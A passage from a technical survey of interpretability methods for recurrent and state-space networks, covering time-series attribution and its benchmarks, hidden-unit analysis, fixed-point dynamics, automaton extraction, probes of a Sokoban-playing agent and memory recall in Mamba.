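MambaLIFT's maps also depend heavily on the reference. All of them satisfy completeness, but the pixel rankings for a black reference and a mean-colour reference had a correlation of only 0.11. With the reference fixed, the rankings still depend on the rule for dividing joint effects. When Kakati and Puhan gave the joint effect to the factor that changes last, the total remained exact, but the correlation with the original ranking was about 0.83.

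Kakati and Puhan then checked whether the credit given to a part of the network predicts what happens without it. On 250 pictures, MambaLIFT attributed 30 per cent of the score difference to memory carried over from earlier scan steps. When they replaced that memory throughout the network with the memory from the reference pictures, the class score rose by an average of 29 per cent of the difference instead of falling by 30 per cent.

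## Attributing a prediction to time steps and variables

Many recurrent networks take several measurements as input at each time step. A network used in a hospital might receive a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and lactate level every hour for two days, then predict whether the patient will survive. To check the prediction, doctors need to know which hours mattered and which measurements mattered in those hours. The patient's record is a grid of time steps by variables. Attribution software for images can run on this grid without modification, but the resulting heatmap is often hard to read or wrong.

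### How a series differs from a picture

A single value in a series may mean little, because the evidence can be a change or a frequency. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026) built a small convolutional classifier by hand to tell oscillations of about 1 Hz (one cycle per second) from oscillations of about 4 Hz. One of its filters passes slow oscillations and the other passes fast ones. Integrated gradients over time marked points at regular intervals, which gave little indication that the network separates the signals by frequency.

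Neighbouring steps also tend to carry the same information. Suppose a network's score is the larger of two successive readings, both equal to 1. Occlusion gives both readings zero, because each can substitute for the other. Shapley values give each reading one half, but if an event lasts for 50 steps, each step may get only a fiftieth of the credit, and a brief spike elsewhere can outrank every step of the event. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows two samples of one heartbeat that have the same height but belong to different waves. A cardiologist interprets the waves, and scores for individual samples don't correspond to anything in that interpretation.

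The third difference concerns the baseline. A black pixel is close to no signal, but 0 °C is a temperature, and a flat line on a heart monitor may indicate an emergency. In standardized data, zero is the average. Replacing a reading with zero can even create evidence. If a network scores the jump between two readings, $|x_2 - x_1|$, a steady pair of temperatures, (37, 37), scores 0, but replacing one with 0 raises the score to 37. Menadjiev and colleagues argue that a stretch of a series has no natural "off" state, and that the choice of filler often dominates the explanation.

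### A benchmark with planted evidence

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, used artificial series in which they knew where the evidence was, as Arras and colleagues did with their addition and subtraction tasks. Each series was a grid of 50 time steps by 50 variables, filled with random values. In most designs, they added 1 to a block of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only those cells distinguished the classes. In others, the class depended on the block's position. Some designs moved the block from one series to the next. In those with the least evidence, it covered less than 5 per cent of the grid. Combining these designs with seven ways of generating the background values gave 70 datasets.

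They compared four networks:

- an LSTM
- an LSTM with an attention mechanism on its inputs
- a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis
- a transformer

They took the networks that classified more than 95 per cent of the series correctly and tried ten attribution methods on them, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, as well as a random ranking. They measured precision (how much of the high attribution falls on planted cells) and recall (how much of the planted evidence the high attribution covers).

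The methods were generally better at finding the right time steps than the right variables. Within an important step, nearly every variable got a high score regardless of its value, so recall over variables was very high and precision very low. No attribution method stood out, and the choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. On the LSTM, masking the highest-scoring cells lowered accuracy about as much as masking cells at random. The masking replaced values with fresh draws from the background distribution, so the series still resembled the network's training data.

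Low recall doesn't always mean a method is flawed, because the network may need only some of the planted cells. High scores on cells that contain only noise are stronger evidence of a flaw.

The same methods worked better when a convolutional network read the whole grid as an image. Ismail and colleagues also fed handwritten digits to a TCN, varying how the pixels were divided into time steps and variables. The maps were readable with 784 steps of one variable, but hard to interpret with 392 steps of two variables or 28 steps of 28 variables. The researchers conclude that the methods fail when time and variables are mixed, but they don't settle the mathematical reason.

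### Temporal saliency rescaling

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), asks about time steps first and variables second. It works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution map for the full series.
2. Set all variables at one time step to zero, recompute the map, and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. The total is the score of that time step. Repeat this for every step.
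3. In each time step that scores above a threshold, repeat the procedure with one variable at a time to get a score for each variable.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the final score of each cell.

On a TCN, adding TSR to plain gradients raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a block in the middle of the series, and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving block. These gains are modest, and the TCN is not a recurrent network. For the LSTM, Ismail and colleagues show clearer example maps.

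A grid of 50 time steps by 50 variables takes up to 2,550 maps instead of one. If only a tenth of the time steps pass the threshold, it takes 300. Another variant takes only 100 maps because it scores each time step once and each variable once, but it can't represent evidence that moves between variables. Suppose the output is the sum of variable A at step 1 and variable B at step 2. Both steps and both variables matter equally, so multiplying the step scores by the variable scores gives all four cells the same score, although two of them have no effect on the output.

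TSR also measures changes in the saliency map rather than in the output. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every input, so TSR applied to plain gradients would score every cell zero. Gradient times input doesn't have this problem. TSR masks with zeros, so it doesn't solve the baseline problem.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity*, combined TSR with integrated gradients to explain an LSTM that finds poorly ventilated regions in lung scans. The network's inputs are 56 measures of brightness and texture over the breathing cycle. In poorly ventilated regions, brightness typically rose and the texture became less uniform as the patient breathed out. These trends are visible only in the measurements themselves, because the attribution map shows only which measures and phases were important.

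### Vanishing saliency in recurrent networks

LSTMs have a further problem, which is that gradients often fade on the way back to early steps. If the routes through the gates contribute little, the derivative of the final hidden state with respect to an earlier cell state is

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T\,\big(1-\tanh^2(c_T)\big)\prod_{j=t+1}^{T} f_j$$

This contains the same product of forget gates that shrinks relevance in LRP. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) derive a similar formula in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, but theirs includes the output gate and the $\tanh$ term at every step. That overstates the fading, because stored content on the direct route passes through the output gate only once, at the end.

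They tested the effect on grids of 100 time steps by 100 variables with a planted block. With the block in the middle, the LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of the series correctly, so it must have used the block. Yet the overlap between its gradient map and the planted cells was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the block near the end, the overlap was 0.019. The map was also blank for an early block, but the LSTM was then right only 53.4 per cent of the time, close to guessing, so there was no evidence for the map to mark.

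Their solution, input-cell attention, changes the network so that the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at each step. This creates a short route from the output back to every input. The overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three positions. The method doesn't help explain an LSTM that is already in use, since the modified network may rely on different evidence.

An experiment with brain scans shows how misleading the fading can be. The networks had to identify which task a person was doing from scans that covered the task and then a rest period. The rest period contained no useful information, and networks trained on it alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70 per cent of the LSTM's most salient tenth of values came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 points, while removing the values that were most salient for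 the modified network lowered it by 6. The modified network's map therefore identified the values the ordinary LSTM relied on better than the LSTM's own gradients did.

### Masks, changed predictions and events

Several methods avoid gradients over the whole sequence by measuring how the prediction changes when information is missing. Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every cell. An optimiser adjusts the mask to keep the network's prediction nearly the same while leaving as few cells as possible visible. Because the mask covers the whole grid, it can find groups of cells that matter together. But it handles duplicate readings arbitrarily. In the example where the score is the larger of two equal readings, keeping the first is as good as keeping the second. A mask also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a reading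 raised or lowered the risk.

FIT, introduced by Tonekaboni and colleagues in 2020, suits networks that update their prediction at every step. It compares predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $p$ is from another set $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death was 10 per cent an hour ago and is 40 per cent after the new readings. The new prediction's divergence from the old one is 0.31. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 30 per cent, a divergence of 0.02 remains unexplained, so FIT gives heart rate a score of 0.29. The score is also positive when a reading lowers the risk. FIT measures a reading's effect only on the prediction made when it arrives, so it can miss a reading that matters hours later. WinIT, a later method, adds up a reading's importance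 over time.

TimeSHAP applies Shapley values to events, where an event contains all the variables at one time step. A record of 48 hours and 32 variables has 1,536 cells but only 48 events. TimeSHAP can also merge older events into one group. Keeping the last ten hours separate and merging the rest leaves 11 players and 2,048 possible combinations, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. Grouping also helps with duplicates, because the two equal readings get the full score of 1 if they form one group. However, Menadjiev and colleagues point out that both TimeSHAP and Dynamask replace removed values with a fixed substitute, which can produce a series unlike any real one.

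### When opposite attributions cancel

The usual test of such methods is to delete the highest-scoring cells together and see how much the prediction changes. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, show that this can reward the worse explanation. Suppose the predicted probability of death is

$$p = 0.5 + 0.3x_1 - 0.3x_2 + 0.05x_3 + 0.05x_4$$

and all four readings are 1, so $p = 0.6$. An accurate method ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. A poor one ranks $x_3$ and $x_4$ first.

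| Ranking | Probability after each deletion | Change after both deletions | Sum of the separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0.6 → 0.3 → 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $x_3$, then $x_4$ | 0.6 → 0.55 → 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The accurate ranking gets zero in the deletion test because its two large effects cancel. Jang and colleagues propose to delete the cells one at a time and add up the changes, as in the last column. Their measure, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), is

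$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1$$

where $F$ gives the probabilities of all classes and $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked cells. With two classes, every change counts twice, so the values in the example double. A companion measure starts with the lowest-ranked cells, whose removal should change little.

A ranking that alternates between supporting and opposing cells can inflate CPD. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, and alternating can keep the prediction in the range where it changes most. Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs of the attributions to order the cells. CPD also depends on what replaces the deleted cells, as other deletion tests do.

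They applied it to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, which predicted deaths from 48-hour intensive-care records in the MIMIC-III database. Extrmask and ContraLSP in the table are later methods that also learn masks. Deleted cells were set to zero.

| Method, on the GRU | Predictions unchanged after deleting 20% of cells together (lower is better) | CPD for the first 50 cells (higher is better) |
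|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.991 | 0.015 |
| Dynamask | 0.974 | 0.052 |
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |

ContraLSP is the best of these methods in one column and the worst in the other. Jang and colleagues also found that ranking cells by signed integrated gradients, instead of by their absolute size, greatly improved the result on the usual test but worsened CPD. The share of predictions left unchanged after deleting 10 per cent of the cells fell from 0.974 to 0.855, while CPD fell from 0.342 to 0.248. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods in the usual test may therefore come from selecting cells that all push the prediction in the same direction.

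### Random masks inside integrated gradients

TIMING changes the path of integrated gradients. With a zero baseline, every point on the ordinary path is a scaled-down copy of the whole series, so the path never shows how the model responds when one part of the series is missing and the rest is intact.

TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while the other cells grow from zero. With $M = 1$ for a cell that grows and $M = 0$ for one that stays, the attribution of variable $d$ at time $t$ is

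$$a_{t,d} = \mathbb{E}_M\left[x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(\alpha\, M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

where $F_c$ is the probability of the predicted class. The hospital experiments used 50 segments, each covering 10 to 48 hours of one variable. To save time, the software draws a new mask at each point on the path instead of computing a full path for every mask.

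The average over masks no longer satisfies completeness. For the score $x_1x_2$ with both readings equal to 1, ordinary integrated gradients give each reading 0.5, but a reading gets 1 if the other stays at 1. When both cases are equally likely, each reading gets 0.75 on average, and the sum is 1.5 although the score changes by 1. TIMING's attributions are therefore useful for ranking cells but not for dividing up a predicted risk.

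On the hospital data, the gain over integrated gradients was small. CPD rose from 0.342 to 0.366, with standard errors of about 0.021. Masking single cells instead of segments gave 0.354. When the substitute values were averages instead of zeros, the scores were 0.172 and 0.177. The gain was much larger on simulated boiler data, where CPD for the top tenth of cells rose from 0.75 to 1.58.

### Attribution to frequencies

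None of these methods can directly show that a network responds to a rhythm. Kechris and colleagues solve this by using the Fourier transform to convert the series into a sum of oscillations, then using integrated gradients to attribute the prediction to those oscillations. The network doesn't change, because the software converts each point on the integration path back into a series before passing it to the network.

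Each oscillation has a strength and a timing, which the transform stores as a complex number $p_i + jq_i$. The method adds the contributions of the two parts:

$$a_i = \int_0^1\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_i}(p_i-\hat p_i) + \frac{\partial g}{\partial q_i}(q_i-\hat q_i)\right)d\alpha$$

Here $g$ is the network's output as a function of the oscillations, and the hats mark the baseline. The attributions still satisfy completeness. Because the Fourier transform is linear, a straight path between two sets of oscillations is also a straight path between the corresponding time series. The attributions in the frequency map therefore have the same total as those in the time map, but the total is split differently.

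For the hand-built classifier, the whole attribution falls on the 1 Hz or the 4 Hz oscillation. If the input has amplitude $a$ and the filter multiplies that frequency by $b$, the attribution is $ab/\pi$, which equals the filter's averaged output. Zero is also a more natural baseline here because it means an oscillation is absent, except for the zero-frequency component, which represents the average level of the series.

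Kechris and colleagues used the method on a convolutional network with attention that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In an example with an error of less than one beat per minute, the attribution fell on the true heart rate and on twice that frequency. In another, with an error of 27 beats, it fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those caused by movement. Deleting the top 3 per cent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats on average, compared with 10 for the top 3 per cent of time points. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a single frequency extends over the whole recording, and deleting a few can remove most of the signal.

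The method works with other reversible transforms too. Kechris and colleagues applied it to a transformer that detects epileptic seizures. They separated the brain recording into independent sources, and most of the attribution fell on the source with the most seizure activity. The user has to choose the transform, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can give a clean but misleading map.

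### Comparisons from 2026

Two comparisons from 2026 use convolutional networks and transformers but no recurrent networks. Menadjiev and colleagues explain convolutional classifiers with GRAIL, which divides a series into regions such as the waves of a heartbeat. A generator fills each missing region with a plausible alternative. GRAIL then uses a version of Shapley values to divide the score among the regions, and it can also give a share to facts such as the patient's age and sex.

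When the test also used generated replacements, GRAIL was more faithful than all its competitors, including TimeSHAP and Dynamask, on six groups of datasets. That test favours GRAIL because it removes evidence the same way GRAIL does. When the test used a fixed substitute instead, GRAIL's score fell from 0.872 to −0.184 on synthetic series and from 0.828 to 0.374 on heartbeats. Each group had only 20 to 100 series.

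In *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on models that predict what a person will watch next. They trained a second copy of each model on histories with random gaps so that it could handle missing items. They then deleted groups of items from the histories given to this copy and measured the correlation between each group's attribution and the predicted probability without that group, where −1 is ideal. Integrated gradients stayed below −0.9 throughout. A method based on raw attention weights reached +0.93 on one transformer, so its ranking was almost exactly backwards. But the second copy may rely on different items than the model being explained does, and the test averages predictions over many people, which can hide errors in individual explanations.

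In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) instead build attribution into a new network. Its final layers combine segments of the series linearly, so each segment's contribution can be calculated directly. They report that it outperforms other attribution methods by 11 per cent on seven datasets. Like input-cell attention, it requires replacing the model, so it cannot explain an existing one.

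The good results of integrated gradients on the GRU seem to conflict with its poor results on LSTMs in the 2020 benchmark. The number of variables may explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues also tested a GRU on artificial data with 100 steps but only three variables, where integrated gradients scored 0.918 for precision and 0.433 for recall. ContraLSP did better on both, at 0.970 and 0.851, although its CPD was lower. Anyone explaining a recurrent network with dozens of variables should therefore first test the method on planted evidence in data with a similar number of time steps and variables.

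## Reading the hidden state of a recurrent network

Attribution can show that a recurrent network relied on a word from forty steps back, but not how the network stored that word in the meantime. Researchers examine the hidden state to find out, but the tools for inspecting units in image classifiers don't transfer directly. A classifier's unit gets its value from a single picture, so a few pictures that activate it strongly can describe it fairly well. A recurrent unit takes a new value at every step, and that value depends on all the input so far, so the same letter can produce a high value in one sentence and a low value in another.

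### Plotting one cell over a passage

The simplest way to read a hidden unit is to plot its value over a passage. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then coloured each character of a passage by the value of one memory cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly until the line break. Another cell was on only inside quotation marks. Others switched on inside comments in the code or rose with the depth of indentation.

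The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells develop on short passages and then work on longer ones.

A coloured passage doesn't show that the network uses the cell, but the network's predictions provide some indirect evidence. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that sees only the previous 20 characters. Line breaks in the novel came about every 70 characters, and the LSTM was clearly better at predicting them. It was also better at predicting a closing brace in the code when the opening brace was more than 20 characters back. The LSTM must therefore keep track of its position in the line and of open braces somewhere, but this comparison can't show that a particular cell is responsible.

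In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) rarely found single units with a clear meaning in text or biological data, apart from units for quotes, brackets and commas. They had more success with a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some of its units turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. They attribute the difference to the songs' more regular long-term structure.

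### Searching for the same pattern elsewhere

LSTMVis is an interactive tool that works with groups of units. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the software lists the units whose activations stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require that these units be off just before or after the phrase. The software then searches the dataset for passages where many of the same units are on and shows the 50 best matches, with annotations such as parts of speech. These matches are the closest equivalent to a page of pictures that strongly activate a unit in an image classifier.

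In one example, the user selected the phrase "a very marked improvement" while examining a network trained to predict the next word of *Wall Street Journal* articles. The matches began with different words and had different lengths, but they were all noun phrases, even though the network had not been trained to identify noun phrases.

Strobelt and colleagues say the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis, so they checked this one separately. They recorded which units were on for every multi-word phrase in an annotated part of the data and projected the patterns onto two dimensions. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups. The hidden state therefore differs between the two kinds of phrase, although the network might not use that difference to predict words.

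### Why activation maximisation is hard for text

Synthesising an input by activation maximisation doesn't work well for text. The method's small steps suit pixels, because every value between two brightnesses is also a brightness. Karpathy and colleagues' networks receive each character as a vector with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. A vector that is 0.6 of a "q" and 0.4 of a "z" isn't a character, and rounding it to the nearest one can undo the increase in activation. Trying every text isn't practical either, because the 87 characters in the *War and Peace* data can form about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ strings of ten characters.

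The search also has to cover the whole passage, not just the current character, because the unit's activation depends on earlier characters. A quote cell, for example, can be on at any letter if a quotation mark came earlier. Even a successful search returns only one of the many passages that switch the cell on. A person would still have to work out what those passages have in common, and a set of real passages is probably more useful for that.

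### The sentiment unit

Researchers can test whether a network uses a unit by intervening, which means setting the unit to a chosen value and measuring how the output changes. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) did this in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, using an LSTM variant with 4,096 units. They trained it on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which is usually one character.

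They then fitted a linear classifier to predict from the network's final state whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on one unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The other units thus add little to this one, but they could still contain the same information.

Radford and colleagues intervened by holding the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. The network wrote praise at 1 and included complaints in every sampled review at −1, though some of the −1 reviews also contained praise, such as one that began "Great little item". They suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The evidence is a set of printed samples, without a count over many reviews, but it shows that the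 unit influences what the network writes.

Why training put sentiment in a single unit is still an open question. Radford and colleagues suspect the cause is the gates, which multiply the memory entry by entry. A decoder can undo a rotation of an autoencoder's code. In an LSTM, however, a rotation would mix the memory cells before the gates act on them separately, and the later weights could not in general undo that. A single memory cell is therefore more natural to interpret than a single entry of an autoencoder's code.

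### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, measured the effect of an intervention over thousands of sentences. They used an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, and tested it on subject–verb agreement. After "the boy near the cars", for example, the network should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", although the nearest noun is plural.

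They fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time, and repeated the test. Only fixing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to around chance, which is 50 per cent. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

| Sentence | Full network (%) | Without unit 776 (%) | Without unit 988 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys probably greet | 99.6 | – | – |
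| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy on ordinary corpus sentences from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, but removing unit 988 had no similar effect. Lakretz and colleagues would probably have missed the singular unit without their artificial sentences.

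Plots of the gates show how the singular unit works:

1. At a singular subject, the input gate opens and the cell stores a strongly negative value.
2. The forget gate then stays close to 1 and the input gate mostly closed, so a noun such as "cars" can't overwrite the value.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The unit's outgoing weights then raise the probability of singular verbs.

The plural unit does the same for plural subjects. This may explain why removing a unit hurts only one kind of sentence. A singular subject leaves the plural unit's cell near zero, so fixing the unit at zero changes little. With a plural subject, fixing it at zero gives the network wrong information instead of no information. Researchers have to choose a substitute value when they intervene on a unit, much as they have to choose a baseline for an attribution.

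Removing units one at a time can also miss information that several units share. No single removal reduced accuracy much on the easy sentences, so Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the network without the two number units. The classifier was accurate for a few words after the subject. At the second noun, its predictions became almost all wrong when the two nouns differed in number, because these other units encode the number of the most recent noun. The network has a simple short-range mechanism spread over many units and a more reliable long-range mechanism in two units.

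A classifier trained on a network's internal activity is called a probe or diagnostic classifier. By itself, it shows only what information that activity contains. *Under the Hood* (2018) also used such classifiers to alter an LSTM's hidden state, which made the network much better at choosing the right verb form.

Lakretz and colleagues also identified a unit that is active while a phrase separates the subject from its verb. It has strong connections to the two number units, so it could control how long those units keep their values. The researchers replicated their main findings in networks trained from other random starting weights.

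### Fixed points and a line of memory

Most units have no such clear role. An alternative is to study how the whole hidden state moves, without interpreting its entries. The simplest case is a network with a single number as its state:

$$h' = a\,h + \text{input}$$

Suppose a positive word has the input 1, a negative word −1 and a neutral word 0. The table shows the state after each word of a five-word review.

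| Word | great | but | the | plot | drags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| State with $a = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State with $a = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.9375 |

With $a = 1$, the state is a running total, and the review comes out as balanced. With $a = 0.5$, "great" contributes almost nothing to the final state, so the review comes out as negative.

A fixed point is a state that stays the same when the input is zero. With $a = 0.5$, the only fixed point is 0, and every other state decays towards it. With $a = 1$, every state is a fixed point, so the network can hold any value indefinitely. A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points that nearby states move towards.

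Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, looked for fixed points in real networks with a method that Sussillo and Barak published in 2013. If $F(h, x)$ is the network's update for the state $h$ and the input $x$, the method minimises

$$q(h) = \frac1N\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of units. The network's weights stay fixed, and the software adjusts $h$ by following the gradient. This resembles activation maximisation, but it searches for a state instead of an input, and the state is continuous even when the input is text. The search starts from many states that the network visits on real reviews. It counts a state as a fixed point if $q$ is below $10^{-8}$, so some of these points may still drift very slowly.

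Near a fixed point $h^*$, a linear approximation describes how the state changes:

$$\Delta h_t \approx J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the distance from $h^*$, and the two matrices contain the derivatives of the update with respect to the state and the input. An eigenvector of $J^{\text{rec}}$ is a direction in which one step only multiplies the distance by a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. It plays the role of $a$ in the example. After $k$ steps, the effect of a word along that direction has shrunk to $\lambda^k$ of its original size, and the memory lasts for roughly

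$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

steps. For $\lambda = 0.5$ that is 1.4 steps, for 0.99 it is about 100, and for 0.999 about 1,000. Yelp reviews in the experiment averaged about 175 words. Over that distance, an eigenvalue of 0.999 preserves 84 per cent of a word's effect, while 0.99 preserves only 17 per cent.

For an LSTM trained to classify Yelp reviews, the search found about 500 fixed points along a single curve, which lined up with the weights of the final layer. At each point, changes to the state decayed most slowly along the curve, where they lasted for about 1,000 words. Changes in the next two slowest directions lasted for about 100 words, and the rest decayed faster. Positive words pushed the state towards one end of the curve, negative words towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network in a random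 state and gave it no input, it settled close to a fixed point within a few steps. They found similar results for four types of recurrent network on three datasets.

So these networks mostly behave like the one-number example with $a$ close to 1, although plots of their individual units look very complicated. The result is convincing partly because the linear approximation also predicts the network's next state with little error.

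However, a simple model that ignores word order also computes a running total of word scores, so such a total can't explain how a network handles "not good". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies this with an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with quickly decaying directions associated with each modifier. The 2019 analysis had left out the fast directions to concentrate on the slowest one.

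The network needs to keep more numbers when there are more classes. According to the review in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for $N$ classes form a simplex with $N - 1$ dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three. $N - 1$ dimensions are enough because only the differences between the class scores affect the decision.

Fixed-point analysis assumes there is a typical input to linearise around. For text, an input of zero works well, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results with the average word vector, which is close to zero. Sensor data may have no typical input, and the fixed points could then move with every reading.

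### Extracting a finite automaton

A running total works for sentiment, but many tasks involve strict rules, such as those that determine whether a string of symbols is valid. A finite automaton can express such rules. It has a limited number of states, and its current state and the next symbol determine which state it enters. Two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 0s, because the automaton only has to switch between "even" and "odd" at each 0.

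*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) builds an automaton by testing the network on chosen strings. It uses an existing learning algorithm, L\*, which first checks whether the network accepts particular strings. If the network accepts the empty string and "00" but rejects "0", then the empty string and "0" need separate states, while "00" may share a state with the empty string. The algorithm continues until it can propose a complete automaton.

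The hard part is checking that the proposed automaton agrees with the network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues approximate this check by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single one, and treating each region as a state of a second automaton. When the two automata disagree, the software runs the network on the strings involved. If the proposed automaton misclassifies a string, L\* gets that string as a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, the software splits one of them.

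The method recovered seven standard small grammars in under two seconds each. In a harder test, the networks had learned random languages whose automata needed up to ten states, and the method found the exact language in 36 of 54 cases within 30 seconds. An older method divides the range of every unit in two, which gives $2^{50}$ regions for a network with 50 units. On the networks in the main test, it often produced automata with more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds.

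Extraction fails when no small automaton describes the network. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced brackets, using examples nested up to 11 deep. No finite automaton can recognise balanced brackets at unlimited depth, because it would need new states for every level. The extracted automata were correct up to a depth of 8, with each counterexample adding one level. The search for counterexamples also found an unbalanced string that one network wrongly accepted, despite its apparently perfect results on more than 44,000 training examples.

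Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100 per cent accuracy on the training and test sets. The search quickly found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After three minutes, the method proposed an automaton with 134 states and near-random accuracy, then ran out of time. The counterexamples are useful even when the automaton isn't, because anyone can confirm that each one is a real error by running the network.

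An accurate automaton describes which strings the network accepts, but not how its units compute the answer. The method also needs a fixed list of symbols and a yes-or-no output. It would suit a sentiment network poorly, because the hidden state can lie anywhere along a line, and an automaton has to divide that line into many separate states.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Studies from 2025 of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban combine probes, interventions and an analysis of the weights. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network is a recurrent agent trained by trial and error, without a built-in planner or a simulator of the game. Its hidden state consists of maps that line up with the squares of the board, which makes it much easier to inspect than the state of a text network.

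Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the memory cells at each square. One probe predicts from which direction the agent will next step onto the square, if at all. Another predicts in which direction it will next push a box off the square. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a route for the agent and the boxes, many moves ahead.

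A probe could detect a route that the agent doesn't use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues added the probe's direction vectors to the memory at chosen squares, which could steer the agent onto a different, longer route. They also found that planned routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and that the plans improved when the agent had extra computing steps before its first move.

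Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of this process to the weights of a similar network. Particular channels represent movement in particular directions, and the convolutional filters extend a path from one square to the next. When paths compete, activation strength determines which one survives. This account explains how the network builds a route, whereas a probe can only detect it. The account covers only part of the network. It also relies heavily on the alignment between memory and board, so the approach may be harder to apply to text.

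### How Mamba stores and recalls pairs

The state-space model Mamba, whose gates raised the same problems for attribution as the LSTM's, also has a memory of fixed size. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how the model looks things up in that memory. In their task, the model reads key-value pairs, such as "A 6 B 3 C 7". When a key appears again, the model has to return its value, so it should return 3 for B.

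Koren and colleagues first simplified Mamba to a single linear layer. A short convolution puts each symbol next to the one before it, so the model can store a value together with its key. Each symbol has a vector, and the memory adds up one product of vectors for each pair. Multiplying the memory by the vector of a new key $q$ retrieves the value:

$$H = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top, \qquad Hq = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n\cdot q)$$

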